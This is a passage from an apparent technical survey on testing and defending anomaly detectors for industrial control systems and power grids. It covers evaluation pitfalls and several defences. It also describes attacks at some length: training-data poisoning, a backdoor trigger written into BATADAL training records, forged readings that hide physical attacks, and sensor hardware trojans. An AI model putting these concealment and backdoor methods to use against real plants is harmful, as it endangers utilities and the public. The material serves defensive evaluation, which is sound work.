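Training data can also be contaminated by accident, such as when someone forgets to label an attack, gets its start time wrong or merges the wrong files. In August 2026, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* compared how such errors affect 11 detectors on SWaT. It added attack moments to the supposedly normal training data, either at random or by choosing those closest to the average normal state. In a third test, it added noise to normal readings. The amounts were 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training data.

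| Detector | What the score depends on | F1, clean data | F1, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction of 30 readings | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| LOF | Density compared with neighbours | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| ABOD | Angles to neighbours | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction of one moment | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | Boundary around normal data | 0.81 | 0.75 |
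| PCA | Linear reconstruction | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| HBOS | Histogram for each sensor | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| CBLOF | Distance to clusters | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | Ease of separating a point | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MCD | Distance from a robust centre | 0.73 | 0.60 |

For the most part, the detectors that did best on clean data lost the most. Adding 1% of random attack moments to the training data reduced the LSTM autoencoder's score from 0.88 to 0.44 and KNN's from 0.85 to 0.34. In their worst cases, LOF, ABOD and KNN did about as well as a program that flags every moment, which would score 0.22 on these data.

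Part of this collapse probably comes from how the study divided the data. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, it assigned individual moments to training or testing at random, so the added moments came from the same attacks as the test moments, often seconds apart. KNN measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training point, so five added moments from one attack can make the rest of that attack look normal. The results are therefore good evidence about an attack that recurs after an earlier instance was left in the training data, but weaker evidence about a new attack.

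The noise had almost no effect, but its standard deviation was only 15% of each sensor's own. The study also set every threshold using clean data that included labelled attacks, which few sites have.

A detector that tolerates accidental contamination of its training data may still be vulnerable to deliberate poisoning. PCA was among the most stable detectors here, yet Rubinstein and colleagues had shown in 2009 that an attacker can poison detectors based on it. Accidental contamination usually includes obvious anomalies, so a site can remove much of it by dropping every moment its current detector flags. The poison used by Kloft and Laskov and by Kravchik and colleagues was designed to pass that filter. A site that retrains its detector should test it against both accidental contamination and deliberate poisoning.

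### Access now in exchange for less access later

Kravchik and colleagues' attacker must know in advance what readings the planned attack will produce. In *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) checked whether their poison also hides other attacks. It did in 26 of 42 combinations of SWaT attacks, but 12 of those 26 involved two gradual attacks that produced small residuals even without poison.

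Walita and colleagues proposed a backdoor instead, a hidden pattern that makes the detector accept whatever comes with it. BATADAL has 12 pumps and valves that are each either on or off, which gives 4,096 combinations, and 4,008 of them never occur in the training data. The attacker picks one of these 4,008 and writes it into 2% to 20% of the training records, next to genuine sensor readings. The autoencoder learns to treat that combination as normal. During a later attack, the attacker reports the same 12 values and can leave every sensor reading unchanged. The attacker doesn't need to know the physics or calculate anything during the attack, whereas a full replay has to replace all 43 values continuously.

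With the most successful triggers and training runs, the best version reduced average recall over 14 attacks from 0.58 to 0.19. On a separate test set, the best single run reduced recall from almost 1 to 0.30, but ten repeats with different random seeds gave recall between 0.44 and 0.55.

The backdoor also requires more access at the start than the other attacks described here. The attacker must be able to edit the stored training data, as an insider or the company that trains the detector could. Even without the trigger, the backdoor lowers the detector's recall on the ordinary test data from 0.60 to 0.47, which an owner with a clean copy for comparison might notice. When the attacker could set only the pumps and valves on one controller, average recall fell no further than 0.52. In the earlier BATADAL tests, attackers confined to one controller reduced recall to between 0.34 and 0.39 without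 altering the training data.

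## Running the test and reporting it

Once the threat model is settled, the steps of the test have to follow a fixed order, because testers who choose a threshold after seeing the attacks can't correct it later. The table lists the steps, a common mistake at each one, and how a reader can spot it.

| Step | Common mistake | Telltale sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the threshold on untouched normal data | Choosing the threshold that scores best on the test data | "Best F1", with no target false-alarm rate |
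| 2. Record recall and false alarms without tampering | Counting a whole attack as caught after one flagged moment | F1 above 0.9, with no unadjusted figure |
| 3. Corrupt values at random | Stopping there | "Robustness" means only added noise |
| 4. Replay old normal readings | Replaying readings that clash with the live ones | Recall is higher than without the replay |
| 5. Attack with changes tuned to the detector | Using a method unsuited to this kind of model | The tuned attack does no better than random changes |
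| 6. Vary the writable channels and the size of the change | Testing one convenient setting | A single row of results |
| 7. Repeat with other data splits and training runs | Reporting the best run | No spread beside the figure |
| 8. Publish the failures | Averaging over all attacks | One recall figure for everything |

### Keeping the test data out of training

To set the threshold, the tester needs normal data that the attacker hasn't altered and the model hasn't trained on. The tester then measures the false-alarm rate on a separate set of normal data, because it can differ from the target rate. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) aimed for 5% with three detectors on a simulated grid and measured 6.7%, 1.1% and 5.6%. They had only 90 new stretches of normal data, so the 1.1% was a single false alarm. To confirm a rate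 below 0.1% with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 independent stretches of normal data without a false alarm.

A careless split can also cause data leakage, where information about the test data reaches the model during training. Readings taken half a second apart are nearly identical, so if a tester shuffles the readings before splitting them, almost every test reading has a near-copy in the training set.

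Hoque and colleagues measured the effect on 1,529 half-second windows of network traffic and electrical measurements. They used a random forest to classify windows as normal operation or one of five kinds of attack. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for these six classes.

| How they split the data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Shuffled windows | 0.96 |
| Unbroken blocks of time | 0.93 |
| Train on the past, test on the next block, eight times | 0.88 (0.77 to 0.97) |
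| Train on the first 75%, test on the last 25% | 0.80 |

They attribute the first drop to leakage and the later ones mainly to drift. Four other kinds of model also did worse when tested on later data. The one that reads five consecutive windows had the highest score on shuffled data, 0.99, and the largest drop, to 0.87. Without shuffling, the four strongest models scored within 0.03 of each other, so the choice of split affected the score more than the choice among those models.

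Even 0.80 may be too high, because each attack came from a separate recording and a classifier could have learned to recognise the recording instead of the attack. The two most influential features were the number of packets and their total length, which could easily differ between recording sessions. Splitting the data by time can't remove this problem, so someone would have to record several attacks and normal operation in one session.

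Logs have a different kind of leakage, because computers repeat the same operations. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2026) tested six classifiers on two old public datasets, HDFS (from a distributed file system) and BGL (from a supercomputer). HDFS has 575,061 sessions but only 589 different combinations of event counts. After a random split, 99.95% of the test sessions had the same event counts as a training session, so a lookup table built from the training data might have done well.

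Xiao and colleagues then kept HDFS sessions with identical counts on the same side of the train/test split. For BGL, they trained on the first 70% of the log and tested on the rest. The table gives average precision, which is close to 1 if the classifier ranks nearly all anomalies above normal data. A random ranking would score about 0.03 on HDFS and 0.10 on BGL.

| Input and classifier | HDFS, random | HDFS, grouped | BGL, random | BGL, by time |
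|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, logistic regression | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Counts, random forest | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Counts, XGBoost | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Event order, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Wording, logistic regression | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Wording, XGBoost | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.68 |

The last classifier tied for first on HDFS with a random split, came last with a grouped split, and was the best on BGL when the data was split by time. The random-split results alone would have given someone almost no basis for choosing a product. The grouped split is harsher than ordinary use, because real logs repeat, but it is a better measure of how a classifier handles behaviour it has never seen.

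Smaller choices also changed the results. The last classifier's BGL score ranged from 0.62 to 0.74 depending on the parser, the program that separates a message's fixed wording from its variable parts. The score rose from 0.68 to 0.80 when the model that represents the wording was given unlabeled messages from the test period. In one earlier stretch of the log, XGBoost on plain counts scored 0.90 and the classifier 0.84. A tester should try more than one period and check that every stage of preparation uses only data from before the test period.

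### How many false alarms in a day

At one decision per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means 86,400 × 0.01 = 864 false alarms a day. Suppose an attack lasts 100 seconds and the detector flags 80 of them. That day then has about 943 alarms, of which 80, or roughly one in twelve, are real. To keep false alarms down to ten a day, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.012%.

The same 1% amounts to about one false alarm every four days if the detector decides once an hour. Readers therefore need to know the time between decisions to interpret a false-alarm rate. In a test on real grid-control traffic, Hoque and colleagues had a rate of 2.4% with two-minute windows, or about 17 false alarms a day. They don't claim that operators could tolerate this many.

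Detectors often flag many moments in a row, and a control room may show a run of 60 flags as one alarm. Reports should give both the number of flagged moments and the number of separate alarms per day. For slow drift, they should also compare the time between false alarms with the damage an undetected attacker can do.

### Point adjustment

Many published scores depend on a rule called point adjustment. If the detector flags any moment of an attack, the tester counts every moment of that attack as detected.

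Suppose a test has 900 normal time steps and one attack lasting 100 steps. The detector flags one step of the attack and nine isolated normal steps.

| Scoring | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each moment separately | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Point adjustment | 1 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Each attack and each false alarm once | 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The detector's output is the same in all three rows. Point adjustment counts one correct flag as 100 but still counts the nine false flags as nine, so precision rises along with recall.

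A detector that flags 1% of time steps at random has a 63% chance of flagging at least one step of a 100-step attack, and a 99% chance if the attack lasts 500 steps. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, tested random anomaly scores on five public datasets. With point adjustment, the random scores had an F1 of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI, higher than all seven published detectors in the comparison. Without it, their F1 was 0.216 on SWaT and 0.109 on WADI, about the same as flagging every step.

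Kim and colleagues also tested an untrained neural network with random weights. Its output is always close to zero, so its residual is roughly the size of the readings. Without point adjustment, its F1 on SWaT was 0.789, and only two of the seven detectors scored higher, at 0.791 and 0.81. Kim and colleagues chose the most favourable threshold for every method, so all these scores are optimistic. But if a new detector can't beat an untrained one, its results don't show that its training helps.

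The argument for point adjustment is that operators sometimes need only one alert to act, but that alert has to come early, and the operators have to pick it out from the false ones. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) counts each attack once regardless of its length, and also limits the delay before the alarm. Kim and colleagues suggest crediting the whole attack only if the detector flags more than K% of it, and reporting results over a range of K.

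Point adjustment is particularly misleading when someone is hiding an attack. In the earlier pumping-station example, forged readings reduced recall during the burst from 0.80 to 0.04. With point adjustment, recall would be 1 in both cases, so the concealment would appear to have had no effect.

### Flaws in the benchmarks

A correct score on a poor dataset can still mislead. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined popular collections from Yahoo, NASA and others and found four problems:

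- Many anomalies are trivial. One line of code, with settings fitted to each series, solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series.
- Some datasets have far too many anomalies. In a few NASA series, more than half the test data is one continuous anomaly.
- Labels are wrong or arbitrary. A record of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, but Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label equally.
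- In some collections anomalies cluster near the end, so a program that always flags the last point does well.

They advised researchers to stop using these collections and to plot the data before trusting any score. They also published a replacement, the UCR archive, in which each series has exactly one anomaly. This makes scoring simple, since the detector only has to locate that anomaly, but it doesn't test whether the detector raises the right number of alarms.

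Liu and Paparrizos (2024), in *The Elephant in the Room*, object that real recordings usually have several anomalies, so labelling only one can leave others unmarked. Their benchmark, TSB-AD, has 1,070 series from 40 datasets, with separate series for tuning and evaluation. They ran 40 detectors on it under the same conditions. Their main measure, VUS-PR, combines precision and recall over all thresholds and gives partial credit for alarms just outside an anomaly. Simple statistical methods often did better than neural networks.

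Some disputes remain after TSB-AD. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) leaves out several TSB-AD datasets because of remaining quality problems, and lists SWaT among the commonly used datasets with flaws. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that VUS scores can rise by chance when the partial-credit zone grows, and subtracts the score a random detector would get.

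Papers that use TSB-AD also describe its protocol in different ways. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) computes scores only on the part of each series after the training data, while *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) evaluates the full series. The second study also rescales each series using its overall mean and spread, which a live detector couldn't know. An attacker's forged values would also affect the rescaling.

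A good VUS-PR score cannot replace a test with an attacker either. VUS-PR averages over thresholds, while a site runs its detector at a single threshold. When Liu and Paparrizos turned multivariate recordings into single series for TSB-AD, they also kept the series on which detectors scored best. This selection favours anomalies that detectors can find, so it might have excluded a well-concealed attack.

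### Making the attacks progressively harder

Testing starts with random corruption because it shows how the detector performs under ordinary faults. It is a weak test of security, since targeted changes of the same size can set off far fewer alarms.

Replay comes next because it requires no knowledge of the detector. The replayed readings should come from normal data outside the training set, recorded at a similar time of day. If recall goes up, the replayed channels are probably inconsistent with the live ones. Replaying a different set of channels may still lower recall, as the earlier results on WADI showed.

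Attacks tuned to the detector need a separate check. Hoque and colleagues attacked the random forest, whose macro-F1 was 0.96 on shuffled data. A random search reduced it to 0.79, but a standard gradient-based method reduced it only to 0.80, because a forest has no gradient and the attacker had to use one from a neural network. An attack that queried the forest itself reduced the score to 0.67 when it could change only the electrical features, and to 0.34 when it could also change the network features. A tester who had relied on the gradient method would have reported 0.80 as the result of a strong attack. All of these attacks edited features directly, so they show weaknesses in the model rather than what an intruder could do to the grid.

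The tester should increase the number of writable channels from one to all of them, and reduce the size of the change until the detector misses the attack or the attack becomes harmless. Hoque and colleagues applied the same approach to the speed of an attack on a simulated grid with 118 buses. The attack slowly shifted the estimated state while leaving the usual residual unchanged. They tested two detectors, one that looked for unexpected changes over time and one that checked whether the estimated state fitted the pattern of normal operation.

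| Shift per step | Caught by change over time | Caught by pattern of states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 14% | 48% |

If the test had stopped at 0.10°, both detectors would have appeared perfect. The second detector caught every attack on a smaller, 14-bus grid, even at 0.02°, but that success didn't carry over to the larger grid. Each figure comes from 50 trials. Catching 50 out of 50 attacks is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 94%, so a report of "100%" should include the number of trials.

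### Different verdicts on the same data

Some detectors use random numbers in training, so retraining them on the same data can change their verdicts. Ahmed and Neamtiu measured this on 55 datasets in *Quantifying the Vulnerability of Anomaly Detection Implementations to Nondeterminism-based Attacks*. With the default settings of the widely used scikit-learn library, a single rerun of an isolation forest missed an average of 4.4% of the anomalies it had previously flagged. On the worst dataset, a single rerun missed an average of 23.6%, and 70% of the correctly flagged anomalies were missed at least once in 50 reruns.

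An attacker can exploit this by resending the same malicious input, without knowing anything about the detector, but the detector has to retrain between attempts. A program that loads a saved model will normally classify the input the same way every time, so the attacker would have to wait for the next retraining. Failed attempts may also raise alarms. Ahmed and Neamtiu assume that a restart reruns the whole detector. A site should check whether this is true of its own software.

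An isolation forest's verdicts vary between runs because each of its trees learns from a random sample. Using more trees and adjusting the sample size reduced the average from 4.4% to 1.4%. Fixing the random seed would make the verdicts repeatable, but the mistakes that seed produces would repeat too. Changing software can have a much larger effect. When Ahmed and Neamtiu switched a one-class support vector machine from scikit-learn to Matlab, more than 80% of the correctly flagged points became misses. A site that changes software should therefore repeat the whole test.

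Run-to-run variation also affects comparisons between detectors. In the grouped HDFS test, average precision had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.24 over five runs, which included different splits. A lead of 0.05 in one run would therefore be very weak evidence that one detector is better.

Reporting only the best run makes this worse. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) gave random detectors several attempts at the 250 series of the UCR archive and counted how often the best attempt came within 10% of the best real detector's score. With affiliation-F1, a measure that gives credit for alarms near an anomaly, a single attempt succeeded on 11% of the series, the best of three on about a quarter, and the best of 41 on 98%. With VUS-PR, the figure rose only from 2% to 8%. Lyu recommends reporting single runs or disclosing the number of attempts. The same applies to attacks, because the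 best run shows what a lucky attacker could achieve rather than what to expect on average.

### Publishing the failures

Average recall can hide an attack that a detector usually misses. In Hoque and colleagues' test on real grid-control traffic, the classifier caught 98% of the windows in which an attacker blocked reports, but only 11% of those in which the attacker changed reported values. Recall over all five kinds of attack was about 45%, far from either figure. The classifier read packet headers, and the changed values were in the packet contents, so more training on the same headers wouldn't have helped. A site could respond to the 11% result by adding a detector that checks the reported values.

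The form below works for a published paper or a site's own test. Where the information is missing, write "not reported" instead of guessing.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Data | Source and year, time between decisions, number of attacks, known flaws |
| Split | Shuffled, grouped or by time; share of test patterns also present in training |
| Preparation | Any use of test data in scaling, parsing or choosing features |
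| Threshold | Data used to set it; target and measured false-alarm rates |
| False alarms | Flagged moments and separate alarms per day |
| Clean result | Unadjusted recall, delay before the first alarm, scores of a random and an untrained detector |
| Attacker | Readable and writable channels, knowledge, aim, checks that the changes are feasible |
| Attacks tried | Random, replay and tuned; range of channels and sizes for each |
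| Worst result | Lowest recall or greatest damage, and the attack responsible |
| Repeats | Number of splits and training runs, spread, and whether the headline figure is an average or the best |
| Failures | Recall for each attack, including attacks the detector missed entirely |

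## Judging defences against an attacker who adapts

The encouraging figures published with most defences mean little unless the attacker in the test knew about the defence and adapted the attack to it. Defences also support very different claims, depending on what they change.

| What the defence changes | Examples | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| The detector | Adversarial training, certified detection, padding | Changes of a stated kind and size do not alter the verdict |
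| The attacker's write access | Authenticated readings, tamper-evident logs | Nobody changed this value after a device signed it |
| The independent evidence | A separate gauge, a signal added to the controls | Forged readings must also agree with something the attacker cannot control |

### Training on altered data

Adversarial training alternates two steps. An opponent program alters the training data so as to mislead the current detector as much as possible, and the detector then trains on the result. Hojjati and Armanfard (2026), in *ARTA*, applied this to an autoencoder. Their opponent replaces some readings in a window with the sensor's average:

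altered window = M × X + (1 − M) × B

X holds the readings, B the averages, and M a number between 0 and 1 for each moment. The opponent tries to raise the anomaly score of the altered window, with a penalty on the size of M. The detector tries to keep the scores of both the original and the altered window low. (The paper describes the penalty as limiting the change to a few moments. In the printed formula, M = 1 leaves a reading alone, so the penalty actually favours replacing most of them.)

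ARTA's training data are all normal, so its opponent is trying to cause false alarms. Someone hiding the burst at the pumping station would instead start from the abnormal readings 50, 62 and 38 and look for changes that lower the score. A detector that scored every window zero would be perfectly stable against ARTA's opponent but would miss every attack.

ARTA does improve ordinary detection. Its average VUS-PR across ten datasets from TSB-AD was 0.40, compared with 0.23 for the same autoencoder without the opponent. It also lost accuracy more slowly than three other detectors when Hojjati and Armanfard replaced 1% to 20% of the values with extremes or added noise that drifts over time. These tests simulate faulty sensors and involve no attacker, so they support a claim about faults only. ROAST mixes simulated attacks into the training data, so it at least trains on the kind of data it has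 to detect.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate replaces the test with a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has thought of. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) gives such a proof for dynamic time warping (DTW), a way of comparing two recordings that allows for small differences in timing. The sequences 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 have an ordinary distance of √2 (the square root of the sum of squared differences), but their DTW distance is 0 because delaying the first sequence by one step gives the second.

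The method works with any existing detector:

1. Make 1,000 copies of a window of 50 readings and add random noise to each, with a standard deviation σ of 0.5.
2. Reduce the noise, score every copy with the detector, and use the median as the new score.
3. Find the largest ordinary distance r for which the verdict cannot change. A change of length r can move the median no further than the percentiles Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) of the original scores, where Φ is the normal distribution function. For r = 0.5 these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If even the 16th percentile exceeds the threshold, no change of length 0.5 or less can silence the alarm.
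4. Convert r into a DTW distance e.

The last step uses two numbers. R is an upper limit on how far changes in timing alone, of up to four steps, could move the window in ordinary distance. M is the corresponding limit for a single moment. If r is no larger than R, then e = 0 and there is no guarantee. Otherwise

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M

Suppose each reading from a single sensor differs by at most 0.1 from any reading within four steps of it. Over 50 readings, R = √(50 × 0.01) = 0.71, so r = 1 gives e = 0.61. If the differences reach 0.2, R is 1.41 and the certificate disappears. Every change inside the DTW limit is also within the ordinary distance r, so the certificate covers a delay only if the delay hardly changes the readings, and the conversion never covers an attack that step 3 did not already cover.

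For one window, the certificate guarantees with 99.9% confidence that no change within DTW distance e can silence or cause an alarm. The verdict can still be wrong, as the last row of this table shows.

| Data and detector | F1 before | F1 with the defence | Windows with a certificate | Average e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAP, COUTA | 0.79 | 0.96 | 51% | 0.04 |
| MSL, COUTA | 0.91 | 0.71 | 56% | 0.06 |
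| Water, TimesNet | 0.78 | 0.55 | 99% | 0.12 |
| UCR-1, DeepSVDD | 0.81 | 0.98 | 75% | 0.35 |
| Credit cards, COUTA | 0.19 | 0.00 | 99.9% | 0.23 |

On the credit-card data, the detector is useless even though almost every verdict has a certificate. Across the 24 combinations of dataset and detector, F1 rose in 13 and fell in 11, so the loss in clean performance ranges from none to severe. These F1 scores use point adjustment, which can make even random anomaly scores look excellent, so the true loss is uncertain.

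Some of the radii are also hard to explain. When σ is 0.5, the paper's formula can certify an ordinary distance of at most about 1.2 with 1,000 copies at this confidence. e cannot exceed that distance, yet the largest values of e reported at that setting are about 2.3. A site should recompute the radii on its own data before relying on the method.

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues also ran a published DTW-based attack with a limit of 1.0, well beyond the average certified distance. On UCR-1, the attack reduced an undefended detector's F1 from 0.68 to 0.08, while the defended one scored 0.95. On MSL, the defended detector scored higher under attack (0.78) than without it (0.71), which suggests that the attack was weak there or the measure unreliable. Outside the certified distance, these results carry no guarantee, and a better attack could overturn them.

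### Why small changes are the wrong limit

Research on image recognition usually limits the attacker to small changes, because a person would notice large ones. But nobody at a control centre can compare a forged pressure reading with the true one, so a reading of 50 looks normal however far it is from the real value.

Suppose one unit in the certificate corresponds to 10 points on the pumping station's scale. To hide the burst, the attacker changes flow from 62 to 51 and pressure from 38 to 50, or 1.1 and 1.2 units. If the readings stay steady over a window of 50, the distance is √(50 × (1.1² + 1.2²)), or about 11.5. The largest average radius in the paper's main results was 0.54, on UCR-1 with σ raised to 2, which is about 1/21 of that distance. If the change is spread evenly over one channel for the whole window, a radius of 0.54 covers only about 0.08 units per reading, or less than one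 point on the scale.

A certificate of this size is still useful against an attacker who can only change a signal slightly, such as someone interfering with a sensor from outside the fence, but it guarantees almost nothing against an attacker who can overwrite a channel.

### Padding the input of a grid detector

In *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026) try to make the detector's input unpredictable. Their detector is a neural network trained on labelled examples to classify a grid's meter readings as normal or false. For each set of readings, a tree-based model identifies the measurements that matter least. The defence then draws new random values from the usual range of those measurements each time and appends them to the input.

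On grids of 14 to 300 buses, the plain network detected 30% to 40% of attacks designed to mislead it. Adversarial training raised this to 59% to 64%, and padding raised it to 92% to 96%. However, the attacker knew the network and its training data but not the padding. Riya and colleagues leave adaptive attacks for future work, though they expect the defence to hold.

In the paper's own comparison, an earlier defence that appended only zeros detected 93.8% of attacks on average, while appending random values detected 93.9%. Randomness therefore added almost nothing, and most of the protection probably came from the attacker preparing attacks for the wrong network. An attacker who knew about the padding could draw many random samples, as the defender does, and look for a change that works on average.

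The mathematical argument for padding is also mistaken. The invisible changes are all the combinations of the columns of H, the matrix that relates the state of the grid to its meters. Adding columns to H alters this set, as the paper states, but it keeps every old invisible change and creates new ones. With three meters and two unknown flows, one more independent column would make every change to the readings invisible. The paper's reference list also contains placeholder authors such as "Author, A.", which is a reason to check its other claims carefully.

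### Authenticating readings

Unlike a better detector, authentication reduces the attacker's access. The sensor and the receiver share a secret key K, and the sensor sends each message M with a tag T = F(K, M), where F is a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ.

At the pumping station, the message might be "pressure, reading 4017, value 38". An attacker on the link who changes 38 to 50 cannot produce the matching tag. Without the reading number, 4017, the attacker could replay an old message with its valid tag. In the list of channels the attacker can change, the entry for this link goes from "overwrite, delay, drop" to "delay, drop". The receiver must still treat missing readings as suspicious, because a detector that keeps using the last value it received is vulnerable to the frozen-data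 attack.

The tag protects a value only after a device has computed the tag. A simple analogue sensor has no computer, so the PLC may have to sign the value instead. An attacker on the wire between the two can then change the signal before the PLC signs it, and an attacker who takes over the PLC also gets the key.

### Logs that reveal later edits

Stored records need a different arrangement, because an intruder may take over the computer that holds both the log and the key. One approach is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short, practically unique number, and each entry's hash also covers the previous hash:

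hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Changing one entry changes every later hash, but the intruder could recompute them all, so someone else has to hold a copy. In Koisser and Sadeghi's *Accountability of Things* (2023), each device sends its entries' hashes and timestamps to a trusted "notary", along with a hash from a running chain. Every hour the notary combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash represents the whole hour. It keeps that hash and about 8 kilobytes of extra data per device, enough to locate an alteration to within a second. It can also issue a receipt, a short list of hashes that proves the log contained a particular entry. A pump controller could keep receipts for the readings it acted on, in case someone later deletes those readings from the sensor's log.

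Nitro, a logging system for Linux that Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) present in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, uses keyed tags and replaces the key after every entry. It computes each new key with a one-way function and overwrites the old one. It also folds every entry's tag into a running total:

new total = old total ⊕ G(K, entry)

Here G produces the tag and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. An intruder who gains administrator rights finds only the current key and cannot compute the earlier ones from it. An auditor who kept the starting key can recompute everything and compare the totals. Nitro occasionally saves an encrypted copy of the total, which shows how much of the log is intact. The encryption prevents the intruder from deleting recent entries and restoring an old total to match.

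Nitro's design accounts for an adaptive attacker. Zhao and colleagues prove that an intruder who knows the algorithm and holds the current key cannot alter earlier entries unnoticed without breaking the underlying cryptography. They also ran two known attacks 20 times each, and Nitro exposed the tampering every time.

Security logs often lose entries when a computer is busy. The table gives the share lost in three of the seven stress tests. QuickLog2 is an earlier tamper-evident system, and eAudit is a fast logger without tags.

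| Stress test | QuickLog2 | eAudit | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mail server | 93.9% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Repeated reading and writing | 98.0% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 30.9% | 0% | 0% |

Nitro also performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better in ordinary applications, measured by the processing time that logging adds. Losing even a few log entries matters, because an entry lost after Nitro has signed it would look to the auditor like one that an intruder deleted.

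Nitro does not protect entries made after the intruder gains administrator rights, because the intruder can sign false ones with the current key. It also cannot stop anyone from wiping the disk, so the site must regularly copy the log to another machine. Verification takes place during an audit, so an anomaly detector that reads the log live could score altered entries unless the site verifies them first.

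### A sensor that signs a false value

Neither a tag nor a hash chain shows that the original entry was true. If the pressure is 38 but the sensor measures 50, the sensor signs 50 and every later check succeeds.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this kind of compromise in *SenTrojan*. During design, manufacture, assembly or maintenance, their attacker alters the analogue circuit that carries a sensor's signal before it is converted into numbers. The sensor works normally until the attacker sends a physical trigger, such as a laser, a sound or a radio signal. Its output then sticks at a chosen value, follows the attacker's signal or fails, depending on the circuit.

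The tests covered 14 altered sensors of six kinds, including light, temperature, pressure and inclination sensors. On each sensor, the trigger worked in 82% to 100% of 50 attempts. Without the trigger, the altered sensors' output was at least 97.8% similar to that of unaltered ones, and none triggered by accident. In a driving simulation connected to a real brake-pressure sensor, the trigger forced the reading to zero and the simulated car hit an obstacle. One alteration, which added no components, lengthened a temperature sensor's wire from 1 cm to 10 cm. This increased the largest error a radio signal could cause from 5.6 °C to 27.1 °C.

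The attack is hard to carry out, since someone must handle the sensor beforehand and later get a trigger to it. Most of the altered circuits were prototypes on separate boards, which anyone opening the case would see. But authentication doesn't make the attack any harder. Wang and colleagues suggest shielding, electrical tests against a trusted reference sensor and comparison with other sensors, though they expect the electrical tests to have trouble detecting changes as small as a longer wire.

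### A separate measurement

Suppose the pumping station installs a second pressure gauge with its own wiring, and the two gauges normally agree to within 2 points. During the burst, the attacker reports a pressure of 50 while the second gauge shows 38. The 12-point difference reveals the attack, even though the forged readings pass the original detector.

The separate gauge also limits slow drift in a way that a better threshold cannot. If that gauge is genuine and accurate, the forged pressure can never differ from its reading by more than about 2 points, however patient the attacker is.

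That protection depends on the two gauges being independent. If both send their readings through the same PLC, one intrusion can change both. If they come from the same supplier, both may contain the same altered circuit. Staff can also remove the protection by accident if they recalibrate the genuine gauge to match the false one. Measuring a different quantity may not help either. The genuine motor current stayed at 50 throughout the burst, so it could not reveal that the flow and pressure readings were forged. When two gauges disagree, someone needs a third measurement, perhaps from a handheld gauge, to find out which one is wrong.

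### A known signal in the controls

A site without a separate gauge can add a secret signal to its commands and check whether its readings respond to it, which old recordings would not do. Porter and colleagues tested this method, called dynamic watermarking.

At the pumping station, the controller might raise or lower the pump's speed slightly at each step, according to a coin flip. Call the change e (+1 or −1), and suppose it moves the next pressure reading by 0.5 in the same direction. Ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 2, so no single reading shows the effect. The detector subtracts the pressure it would expect without the change, multiplies the remainder by e, and averages the results over many steps. The average is about 0.5 for genuine readings but about 0 during a replay, because the old readings responded to different coin flips.

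Collecting 400 readings takes nearly seven minutes at one reading a second, and their average has a standard error of about 0.1. If the alarm sounds when the average is below 0.25, false alarms and missed attacks would each occur less than 1% of the time. Halving the variation would disturb the pump less but quadruple the wait.

The method fails if the attacker can read the secret variation as the controller sends it, because the attacker can then add the expected response to the forged readings. It also cannot test readings that the controls hardly affect, such as the level of a river that feeds the station.

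A more serious weakness is that an attacker can adjust live readings instead of replacing them. To hide the burst, the attacker can add 12 to each pressure reading and subtract 11 from each flow reading. The adjusted readings look normal and still respond to every coin flip, so the average stays near 0.5. Altering a sensor to add a constant bias would have the same effect, without the attacker having to read anything. A site that adds such a signal should test it against adjusted live readings as well as replay.

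## Applying the results to deployed systems

Erba and colleagues cut an autoencoder's recall on the WADI water testbed from 0.68 to 0.12 by forging the readings of a single controller. The experiment only partly shows how vulnerable a similar detector at a water company's plant would be, because the attacker began with control of the controller and a copy of the detector. An intruder at a real plant would first have to get both.

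### Five links between a test and real damage

An attacker who wants to do damage unnoticed has to succeed at every one of these steps:

1. Get the access that the test assumed, to the same kinds of channels.
2. Keep it until the damage is done. If a replay stops halfway through a burst, the true readings reappear.
3. Know enough about the plant and, for some attacks, about the detector.
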